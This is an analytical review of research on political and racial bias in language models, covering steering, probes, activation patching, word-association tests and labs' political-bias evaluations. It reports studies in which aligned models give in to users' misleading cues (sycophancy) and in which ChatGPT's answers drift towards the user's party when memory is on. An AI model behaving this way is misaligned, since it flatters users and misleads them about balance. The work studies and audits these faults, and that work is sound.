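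But the pushes pointed in different directions. At strength 6, the full direction moved the partisan score by 12.00, while no single feature moved it by more than 1.46. (A push of 6 along a direction of length 1 should move the score by 6, so these scores are apparently on a different scale from the earlier ones.) If the pushes were equally long, the ratio of these shifts is the cosine between the full direction and the most partisan feature's direction. It is about 0.12, so even that feature pushes mostly perpendicular to the full direction. Matching the full direction's effect would take a push about eight times as long, which would probably ruin the text.

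Tam compared the full direction with the single features on the same 12 prompts, but she reports only how the full direction changed the score, not how it changed the text. The format may also have differed between the studies. In the earlier study, the aligned model's completions read like continuations of web articles, with bylines and quotations, whereas in the later one they read like chat answers. The chat format may itself keep the model's style balanced.

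Tam's selection method may also have picked features that are poor for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the input from features that affect the output. In two Gemma 2 models, one feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" produced coherent sentences about hair. Few features scored highly on both detection and effect, and in the middle layers most scored low on both. Tam chose her features by the tweets that activated them, in a layer just over halfway through the model. Poor feature selection can't be the whole explanation, because one of her features did change the base model's text.

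Steering a single feature can still change an aligned model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in the aligned Llama 3.1 8B that was active when the model answered open-ended questions about what fascinated it. Steering with this feature at strength 10 put words such as "consciousness" and "intelligence" into 50% to 80% of answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, where they had not appeared before. Most of these answers were still coherent. The steering may have worked because the researchers chose the feature from the model's own answers instead of from texts written by others.

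Steering has also changed other aligned models' political answers, as in the multilingual experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues, so "severed" is too strong. Tam has shown only that two policy features, at the strengths she tried, had much less effect on the aligned model's text than on the base model's.

### The parallel with toxic language

Tam's account resembles an earlier finding about insults and swearing. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. Besides attention heads, each layer of such a model has a feed-forward part, whose output is also a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

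output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + ...

The weight m of each vector depends on how well the incoming activation matches a pattern the model has learned. Unlike an autoencoder's features, these vectors are among the model's parameters, so researchers can check directly whether training has changed them. Lee and colleagues found vectors that made toxic words more likely.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alignment method that makes the preferred continuation in each pair more likely relative to the other. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic vectors had hardly changed, with a cosine above 0.99 between their old and new versions. Instead, many small changes elsewhere had shifted the incoming activations so that they matched the toxic patterns less well, which lowered the weights m.

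Lee and colleagues have better evidence for intact structure than Tam does, because they compared the same parameters before and after training, and only one known round of training separated the two models. Tam attributes the changes in Llama to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training guided by people's preferences. But her comparison covers all of the model's alignment training, including the stage in which it learned from example answers.

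In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of the toxicity finding. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, they gave only the most toxic neurons (each neuron sets the weight of one vector) the activations they have after DPO. This produced 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity, with about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which moved towards toxicity.

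If alignment training works similarly for politics, the inactivity of five policy features may have little to do with why the answers are balanced. But it is probably still true that neutrality may be fragile if the underlying capacity remains.

### Was the structure there before alignment?

The claim that alignment training left the partisan structure intact requires evidence that the base model had it. The base model probably did, because BERT, which had no alignment training of this kind, already contained a partisan subspace. But Tam has not tested this in Llama, and studies of other properties show that a base model sometimes has the relevant structure and sometimes lacks it.

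Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in the base and aligned versions of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Alignment training largely preserved the truthfulness direction but replaced the refusal direction. A truthfulness probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the aligned model as the aligned model's own probe, usually within four percentage points, and the two models' truthfulness directions were almost equally good for steering. Adding the aligned model's refusal direction made the aligned model refuse all of the harmless requests in the test, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%.

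In a study of five model families, the tendency to follow misleading cues seemed to come mostly from alignment. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added such cues to multiple-choice questions, for example a user's remark that the answer is C. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from the right answer to the suggested one 11 times, and the aligned version did so about 5,950 times. Three other families showed the same pattern, but in Qwen 2.5 the base model switched more often than the aligned one.

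A base model could represent such a cue without acting on it. To test this, Gupta and colleagues also gave the base and aligned versions of each model identical prompts and trained probes on the base model's activations to predict on which questions the aligned version would give in to the cue. Those questions might just be harder, so they repeated the test without the cues. Outside Qwen, the cues raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the aligned models, the corresponding directions outperformed random ones by 0.20 to 0.31. The base and aligned directions were nearly unrelated, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10.

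Partisanship is probably closer to truthfulness than to giving in to a user's hint, since a model can learn who says "death tax" from ordinary text. Evidence from models' answers supports this. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the political stances in training data correlate strongly with models' behaviour, that this correlation already exists in most base models, and that it persists through later training. However, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found that instruction training can change the direction of a model's bias. They put human survey answers in the prompt so that they could compare base and aligned models on the same questions.

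Tam already has the data for a simple test that is still missing for Llama. She could train a probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets, in the same plain format, and apply it to the aligned model. If it separated the parties about as well as the aligned model's own probe does, the partisan direction would have persisted through alignment much as the truthfulness direction did.

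## Neutral answers alongside biased associations

If alignment training leaves many of a model's associations in place, they could still influence tasks the training didn't cover. Researchers have tested this mainly with stereotypes about race and gender, because developers work hard to prevent offensive answers on those subjects. The researchers ask a model whether it agrees with a stereotype, then give it an indirect task and check whether its answers follow the same stereotype.

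### Asking for agreement and asking for pairs

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test to chatbots in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and told it to write one label after each word. Half of the words might be about weddings and half about offices. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but the word task includes no such statement for it to reject.

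The score for this list is

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1

The score is 1 if every label follows the stereotype, 0 if the labels are unrelated to it and −1 if they all go against it. When GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy", five of the seven "girl" subjects were arts or humanities and five of the seven "boy" subjects were science or mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. It also labelled eight pleasant words "white" and eight unpleasant words "black", for a score of 1.

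Psychologists call attitudes that people state explicit, and associations that indirect tests detect implicit. These terms can mislead when researchers apply them to a chatbot, because a labelled word list and an answer to a direct question are both part of the model's output. A difference between the two shows that the model behaves differently in different tasks, but it doesn't by itself show anything about the activations. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, renamed the measure from "LLM Implicit Bias" to "LLM Word Association Test". Both versions warn against comparing the scores with those from the human test.

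### Eight chatbots and 21 stereotypes

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four Llama-based models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had done well on existing bias tests. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

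The pairing task showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Judging by the reported test statistic, the average score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, so the bias was clear on average but individual answers varied a lot. The bias was strongest for race, particularly when the label was "black". It was weaker for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to score higher.

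Bai and colleagues also tested whether the models made biased decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. The models refused to make about 20% of the decisions but didn't refuse any of the word lists. Across all the tasks, the reported statistics imply that about 61% of decisions went against the marginalised group, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

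In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the pairing score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so the pairings it had just written may have influenced its decision. The decisions also closely matched the word lists. In one, a Black and a White preschooler had to draw either "painful" or "joyful". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well their tasks represent real decisions. As with Katô and Miyao's pronoun system, an association predicts behaviour best when the behaviour depends on the same words.

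The bias was smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Even a difference this small can produce a consistent choice when the model has to send one student to science and another to humanities.

### Llama 3 before and after alignment

All eight of these models were aligned, so the study can't show what alignment training changed. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, using 9,232 prompts in two closely matched forms. In one, the model has to assign "black" to one of two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and "white" to the other. In the other, it rates its agreement with a statement that makes the same pairing. The prompts use words for weapons and harmless objects, words for guilt and innocence, and pleasant and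 unpleasant words.

| Llama 3 70B | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Stereotypical pairings | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The aligned model rejected nearly all the stereotypes but followed them more often than the base model in the pairing task. This may not mean that alignment strengthened the association. Base models are poor at following instructions, and the base model's 49.6% agreement with the stereotypes is about what random answers would give. If some of its pairings were also random, they would pull its pairing result towards 50%. Alignment could then have raised the percentage just by making the model better at the task.

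Sun and colleagues also had the model always produce its most likely answer, so a model that only slightly favoured the stereotypical pairing on every prompt would score 100%. The 91.4% therefore shows how consistently the model favoured that pairing but not how strongly.

The result depended heavily on the labels. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the aligned model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time, which means it assigned the negative words to the white-sounding names more often than not. When they told it to treat black and white purely as colours, it made the stereotypical pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as with no explanation. The model apparently treats the two words as colours unless the prompt makes clear that they refer to race.

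### Reading a word's sense with activation patching

Sun and colleagues tested this explanation in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes.

They first asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. They used "something" as a placeholder because it made the two answers about equally likely. Next, they gave the model a pairing prompt and saved its activations at "black" and "white". Then they asked the first question again, but replaced the activation at "something" with a saved one. If the saved activation represents a color, "color" should become more likely.

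score = (change in probability of "color") − (change in probability of "race")

If "color" rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and "race" falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the score is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. A positive score means the activation is read as a colour, and a negative score means it is read as a race. The table gives averages over all the layers from which the researchers took activations.

| Labels in the original prompt | Aligned, pairing | Aligned, agreement | Base, pairing | Base, agreement |
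|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", unexplained | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model's pairing task, the unexplained labels scored almost exactly the same as labels described as colours. The names scored strongly negative, so the method can detect race in this model when the prompt makes it clear.

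Sun and colleagues conclude from the base model's near-zero scores that it represents both senses, and that alignment made the model less aware of race. The table doesn't support this comparison well. The base model's scores barely differ between names and words described as colors, so the method may not work in that model. Its scores would also be near zero if it were bad at answering the question about race and color.

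The models also described their own activations in words, and the aligned model gave 74% fewer race-related descriptions on the pairing prompts. But alignment may have made the model less likely to mention race, regardless of what the activations represented.

### Restoring the racial sense

Sun and colleagues next tested whether the missing sense affects the answers. They saved the activations at "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the pairing prompts. In the aligned 8B model, stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The drop was largest for weapons, from 90% to 57.5%, and smallest for guilt, from 100% to 82.5%. Inserting the activations in early layers reduced stereotypical pairings the most, while inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

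This is fairly good evidence that the racial sense matters, although the researchers don't report a control that inserts activations from, say, "Color: black and white". Some of the drop could come from the insertion disrupting the model, since random errors would also move the result towards 50%.

They also trained the model further on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" refer to race, which lowered stereotypical pairings to 42.4%. The cause of this drop is less clear. The examples also discuss discrimination, such as unequal enforcement of workplace rules, so the model may have learned to detect bias in general.

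The 8B model was also not neutral to begin with. It gave biased answers to the direct questions 61.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The neutral answers therefore come from the 70B model, while the evidence about activations comes from the 8B model.

### Less representation of race, more bias

In Llama 3 8B, the biased pairings came with little internal representation of race, and adding more of it reduced them. One would expect the opposite on a simple view of hidden bias, in which a model represents a loaded idea internally but the idea doesn't appear in its answers. A researcher who took a weak race signal as a sign of fairness would have misjudged the prompts that produced biased pairings. The same caution applies to the silent policy features in Llama 3.1.

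Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race triggers guardrails the model learned during alignment, while representing "black" as a colour does not. The patching results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't locate any guardrails in the model or show that the inserted activations triggered them.

The model must still represent a loaded connotation of "black", since it pairs the word with "guilty" even when it reads it as a colour. It seems to lack the information that the word might refer to people. One could project the activations at "black" onto an evaluative axis before and after restoring the racial sense. If the word stayed equally unfavourable while the pairings changed, the later layers would be responding differently to the same connotation.

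### Are the pairings about people?

English uses "black" for bad things in many expressions that have nothing to do with race, such as "black mood" and "blacklist". A model that pairs "black" with "tragic" may have learned these expressions rather than an association with Black people. The results from the 70B model support this explanation. Telling the model to think only of colours changed almost nothing, and using names reversed the bias.

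Sun and colleagues reply that they count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. This is a reasonable standard for a public chatbot, because a user who sees "black" next to "guilty" can't tell which sense of the word produced the answer. But under this standard, a biased pairing is not evidence that the model associates Black people with guilt.

The objection does not explain the bias in the hiring decisions in Bai's study, because those decisions were about people the prompts identified as Black and White. That bias was weaker than the bias in the word lists.

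### A probe for questions that models decline

An earlier study looked for bias in the activations of models that wouldn't answer at all. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, asked models which of two words was more positive. Aligned models answered when the words were "sad" and "happy" but tended to decline when they named, for example, two ethnic groups. The researchers trained a linear probe on harmless pairs and then applied it to the pairs that the models declined to compare. The probe uses the difference between the activations at the two words:

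P(first word is more positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · (h₁ − h₂)))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations and θ is the probe's list of weights. The researchers trained separate probes on moral and immoral actions, on emotions, and on pairs of numbers, and averaged the results. In the number pairs, the larger number counted as more positive.

Researchers compared the names of left-wing and right-wing ideologies. The probes rated the left-wing name as more positive in 73% of pairs in Llama 2 7B, 64% in Llama 2 70B and 60% in Mistral 7B. Twelve of the 13 models leaned left by this measure. The exception was a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that had been further trained on posts from a far-right 4chan forum. It favored the left-wing name in 45% of pairs, compared with 71% for the original GPT-J, which supports the idea that the scores reflect the training text.

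Tang and colleagues call the scores the model's implicit preferences, which goes too far. The probe is an evaluative axis, and it shows that the activations encode more favourable associations for one set of names, not what the model would have answered if it hadn't declined. The result also depends on which ideologies represent each side. If the right-wing list included fascism, for example, a left lean on the list wouldn't imply a left lean on taxes. Since the original GPT-J also leaned left without any alignment training, a left lean alone isn't a sign that alignment has concealed something.

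### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated Bai's pairing task with and without reasoning in models from late 2024 and 2025. They tested 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, running each one 50 times per model and condition.

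| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most convincing, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in a single model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in more than reasoning. For Llama, the researchers only added an instruction to reason step by step.

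Reasoning reduced bias most for race and guilt and had almost no effect for skin tone, where the labels were words such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones note that these words have prominent meanings unrelated to people. This fits Sun's explanation, since reasoning should help most when it leads a model to identify a task as concerning a social group.

The second experiment is more relevant to connotation in general. It tested words that seem neutral but usually appear near positive or negative words. "Cause", for example, tends to occur with words like "damage", and "restore" with words like "peace". When asked directly how positive these words were, the models rated the two groups similarly, although a comparison with only four words in each group could easily miss a modest difference. In the pairing task, the models tended to match "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant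 ones, and reasoning made no significant difference.

In GPT and Claude, reasoning seems to reduce the evaluative associations the models have learned to treat as objectionable, but it doesn't remove evaluative associations in general. Apsel and Jones think alignment training is the likely reason, but they could observe only the models' behaviour.

### Explicit and implicit political stereotypes

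In *The Hidden Bias*, the closest political study, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured explicit stereotypes by telling a model in English to answer as, say, a French-speaking person, and implicit ones by asking the questions in French without that instruction. In both cases, they recorded how far the model's answers moved from its usual ones in English, on scales from −1 (left or libertarian) to 1 (right or authoritarian).

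Asking questions in another language often changed a model's answers more than telling it to be a speaker of that language. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed its answers when told to be a French speaker, but questions in French moved them 0.24 to the right on economics and 0.22 towards authority. In GPT-4.1 mini, the Czech persona moved the economic score 0.26 to the right, and questions in Czech moved it 0.49. The persona had the larger effect in some cases, such as Llama 4 in Italian.

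Löhr and colleagues interpret these shifts as latent stereotypes, but less consistent answers could produce many of them. All eight models started well to the left on economics, scoring from −0.57 to −0.92, while random answers would average 0. A model that was worse at Czech and answered more erratically would therefore appear to move right. In Czech, GPT-4.1 mini moved only from −0.83 to −0.33, which is still on the left. The translations and the political content of each language's training text could also shift the scores without any stereotype about the language's speakers.

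The study also doesn't reproduce the pattern in Llama 3 70B. The models' ordinary answers were openly left-leaning, so there were no neutral answers to contrast with biased associations.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, come closer to a political word association test. They used lists of the first three words that people and three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku) associated with each of about 12,000 cue words, and linked each cue to its responses in a network. Then they placed a quantity at "democrat" or "republican", let it spread along the links, and measured how much of it reached words associated with each of eight emotions.

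Words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness were more strongly linked to "republican" in the human and Mistral networks, but to "democrat" in the Llama 3 network. Haiku was close to neutral, and people showed the largest differences. These results don't suggest that the models share a hidden lean. They are tentative, because Abramski and colleagues represented each party with a single word and scaled the numbers differently for politics than for their other tests.

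### From race to party

The results on race show that a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it in another task. The same could happen in politics, so a model's balanced answer about the estate tax doesn't guarantee that its summaries or recommendations will be balanced. The percentages from the race results don't apply to politics.

First, "black" has two common senses, and Sun's explanation depends on the model using the wrong one. Some political words, such as "liberal", are similarly ambiguous, but most matched partisan phrases, like "death tax", have only one sense.

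An unbiased pairing is also harder to define for politics than for race. Random assignment of guilt to Black and White people is a sensible standard for race. But pairing "Republican" with "tax cuts" and "Democrat" with "gun control" is accurate, and a model that paired them at random would just represent politics less well. A fair test would have to use words of praise and blame, such as "honest" and "corrupt", and even then the model could not give a balanced answer.

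Alignment training may also differ between race and politics. Developers train models to reject racial stereotypes, but on political questions they often want them to present both sides. A model might have learned to balance its arguments without learning to notice loaded names. Partisan phrases would then behave like "cause" and "restore" in Apsel and Jones's second experiment, and reasoning wouldn't help much.

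Sun's result suggests how slant could enter neutral-sounding text without a strong partisan representation. A model that didn't represent "death tax" as a Republican phrase might copy it from a source into a summary as if it were the tax's ordinary name. To test this, one could ask a model for neutral summaries of articles that use the phrase and measure the activation at "death tax" along a partisan axis. If the model kept the phrase more often when the partisan signal was weak, and strengthening the signal made it switch to "estate tax", the partisan representation would be helping the model write neutrally.

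## Does neutral wording conceal loaded internals? The argument premise by premise

Some researchers describe a chatbot's political neutrality as a cover for something else. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam calls it a mask with the partisan structure intact behind it. Löhr and colleagues write of a veneer of neutrality that may hide the worldview of the people whose ratings shaped the model. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

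1. A model's activations encode evaluative and partisan associations.
2. These associations are the model's own leanings, and not only knowledge of how other people speak.
3. They are active while the model writes neutral text.
4. They affect something the reader can't see in that text, such as which facts it includes, what it emphasises or what the model decides later.

Therefore, neutral wording conceals loaded internals.

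The evidence for premise 1 is good, and it gets weaker from there. The conclusion also depends on what "neutral" and "conceal" mean.

### Wording, treatment and representation

Output neutrality requires both neutral wording and neutral treatment. Wording is neutral if it doesn't imply approval or blame and doesn't mark the writer as a member of a political camp. Treatment is neutral if the text gives each side comparable space, evidence and effort.

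Neutral wording and neutral treatment don't always go together. Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade pairs of answers to opposing political requests, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a recurring error in which GPT-5 passed a pair as even-handed although one answer sounded neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Conversely, a model that writes an equally good campaign speech for each party treats them neutrally, even if each speech is full of that party's favourite phrases.

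A model has neutrality of representation, on a loose standard, if its activations don't place one side's people, phrases or positions closer to "good" than the other side's. On a strict standard, its activations must contain no information about party or connotation. In Kozlowski's study, Llama 3.1 8B without a persona roughly met the loose standard, since "liberal" and "good" were almost unrelated. It fell far short of the strict one, because a short instruction could bring out either party's associations. "Loaded internals" could mean a failure of either standard, but only a failure of the loose one sounds like bias.

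### What the activations encode

Probes can tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones and can roughly predict how members of Congress vote, so models almost certainly encode partisan associations. The probes also pick up names, subjects and even the use of numbered points, so a "partisan" direction may have less to do with connotation than its label implies, which is a good reason to distrust any particular score. But a difference in subject can't explain why "estate tax" and "death tax" get different vectors, since both name the same tax.

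Premise 1 is also undemanding. A table of word2vec vectors satisfies it, and nobody would accuse the table of hiding its politics.

### An interpreter and a dictionary editor

At the trial of a man accused of threatening a neighbour, a court interpreter might have to translate a witness's account of what he shouted, including an ethnic slur. She has to find an equally offensive word in the language of the court, since a milder one could weaken the case and a harsher one could strengthen it. To do this she must know how hostile the slur is, whom it targets and what kind of person uses it. A probe trained on her brain activity, if such a thing were possible, might well detect all of that, but it wouldn't show that she despises anyone.

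Similarly, a dictionary editor who marks words as derogatory must be good at recognizing contempt in language, but she can do this without feeling it.

Training should give a language model this sort of knowledge, and the persona experiments suggest that much of what the probes detect is this knowledge. Switching the persona changed which camp's words lay nearer to "good", whereas a one-sentence instruction doesn't usually reverse people's own prejudices.

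Models' answers can change with a persona in the same way. When Löhr and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as a white person, its economic score moved 0.61 to the right on their scale from −1 to 1, although its usual answers were well to the left. The same instruction didn't move Llama 4's economic score at all. So how a model represents a group's views can differ from its own default answers. That representation can also be wrong, which can cause errors without any hostility, as when an interpreter translates badly because she mistakes a harmless word for a slur.

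Defenders of premise 2 can reasonably reply that we know the interpreter has opinions besides her professional knowledge because she is a person. It is much less clear that a model has anything besides its learned associations. If a model has leanings, they are presumably how it behaves when nobody has told it whose views to express.

By that standard, many models do lean. Rozado had chatbots write about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and the text tended to be more positive about those on the left. Base models showed the same tendency much more weakly. This lean is in the text, so anyone who collects enough of it can measure it. The lean need not come from the associations that probes detect, since the Llama model that represented "liberal" and "good" separately still tended to endorse liberal positions.

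The dictionary editor's politics could also show in which words she leaves unmarked. Suppose she labels "illegal alien" as loaded but treats "undocumented worker" as plain English. A conservative could fairly complain, even if she has correctly recorded who uses each phrase. A model could show a similar leaning by treating one side's vocabulary as neutral. To check, one could give it passages containing loaded phrases from both parties, tell it to make the wording neutral, and count how many of each party's phrases it replaces. If it always removed "death tax" but left "common-sense gun laws", that would be a leaning in the sense premise 2 requires, and finding it wouldn't require a probe.

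### Activity during a balanced essay

In the balanced essays that Kim and colleagues studied, the probe's reading followed whichever side the text was presenting, so premise 3 looks true.

But this kind of activity is harmless, and the task probably requires it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets Claude the goal of passing an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. A model probably couldn't do that if its activations were the same for both sides.

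The argument needs a lean that persists through the whole essay. Suppose a probe scores an essay's five conservative sentences at +1 each and its five liberal sentences at −1 each. Every sentence is loaded, but the average is 0. If the scores were +1.2 and −0.8, the average would be 0.2, which might reflect a lean or a badly placed zero, a problem that both Kim's and Tam's scores have. To find out, one could run the same model on an essay that editors from both parties had approved. If that essay also averaged 0.2, the badly placed zero would account for the whole apparent lean. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam reports a comparison of this kind.

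Some evidence counts against premise 3. All five of Tam's policy features were inactive on the prompts that Llama answered neutrally, though she looked at only one activation per prompt. A defender of the premise can answer that five features are very few, and that a small change could upset the balance among the others, which nearly cancelled out. Tam argues in *The Neutral Mask* that a model's representation of its user might be enough to do this. She doesn't test this in Llama, but one can look for the effect in chatbots' responses.

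### Slant that a single answer doesn't show

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured the partisan lean of ChatGPT's answers just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. ChatGPT answered the same questions four times in each user's own account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

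With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone hardly differed, so the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. This is close to what premise 4 describes. A user sees one answer and cannot know what ChatGPT would have stressed for somebody else.

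The effect is small, however, and the results are preliminary. Turning memory on changed the slant by only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, beyond the usual variation between answers. The results also don't support premise 2, because an answer that shifts towards the user's politics doesn't reflect a fixed leaning in the model. And since the researchers had no access to ChatGPT's activations, they couldn't tell whether it had represented the user as a Democrat or had just picked up on the subjects the user cared about.

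Word choice can also have a slant that readers can't detect in any single answer. Someone who reads one recommendation on health policy won't notice the preference for Democratic phrases that Rozado found across thousands of texts. However, Rozado cautions that Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case a writer with no political leaning might score as slightly Democratic.

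The experiments on race are the best behavioural evidence for premise 4, because models that reject a stereotype when asked about it still follow it when they pair words. But indirect tests don't always reveal something that direct questions miss. Löhr and colleagues found that what they call implicit shifts went in broadly the same direction as explicit ones in most of the eight models they studied. The two Gemini 2.0 models were the main exceptions.

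All of this evidence comes from outputs. By comparing many answers, auditors have found slants that a single reader can't see, and so far they have done so without examining the model's internals. None of these studies traces a slant in emphasis back to a partisan direction in the activations, and premise 4 depends on that link. Without it, the loaded internals and the slanted emphasis might be unrelated.

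### What the laboratories' own tests measure

Anthropic tests for political bias with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposite sides, for example by asking for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one defending the Republican alternative. A Claude model grades whether the two answers show similar depth and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether either is a refusal. Mythos 5.1 scores 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

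OpenAI's test, which it describes in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), has about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each phrased from five political angles. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without a good reason

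OpenAI accepts that bias can lie in what an answer emphasises or leaves out, and the fourth fault is meant to cover this. But its test excludes web search, so it doesn't cover the choice of sources. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure counts all responses, most of which aren't about politics, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

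Both tests measure wording and treatment, and the political scores come from the model's responses alone. Anthropic's system card also includes analyses of the model's internals, but they belong to a separate assessment of alignment.

Using models as graders also has a drawback, because two models trained on much the same text could consistently miss the same slant. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic rightly takes this as a sign of consistency, but some of the agreement could come from shared errors.

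A model can also score high for even-handedness and still lean to one side. For example, it could write equally strong essays for and against the death penalty on request, but argue against it whenever someone asks whether it is a good idea. It would get a perfect score on the pair of essays. Anthropic's test includes some requests for the model's opinion, but they are only one of nine types of task.

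This may partly explain why journalists got such different results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test of six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Anthropic's 2025 test, by contrast, the best Claude and Gemini models of the time were within three points of each other. The two tests used different models and questions, so neither result refutes the other.

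A model's measured slant also depends on which country's politics it is compared with. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues before the Swedish election and compared each text's stance with those of the parties in parliament. Every model except Grok usually ended up near the middle, and GPT, the most one-sided model in the Washington Post test, mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts. GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers in the Post test included support for single-payer health care and opposition to the death penalty. Neither position would put a writer on the left in Sweden, which has tax-funded health care and no death penalty.

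### Is neutrality attainable?

Even within one country, it can be unclear what a neutral answer would contain. Suppose a chatbot has room for four arguments about the estate tax. It could take two from each party, or choose them in proportion to how many economists, or how many voters, find them convincing. Each rule is neutral in some respect but produces a different text, so an instruction to be neutral doesn't settle which to use. Drawing arguments at random wouldn't help, because someone must first decide which list to draw from, and a list of published arguments may contain far more from one side.

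Political philosophers have found a similar problem with the neutrality of the state. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and considered neutrality of effect impossible. For example, very few estates owe the estate tax, and a summary that mentions this will help the tax's defenders, while leaving it out would help their opponents, whatever the writer intended. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) applies the point to chatbots and adds that declining to act can also favour a side.

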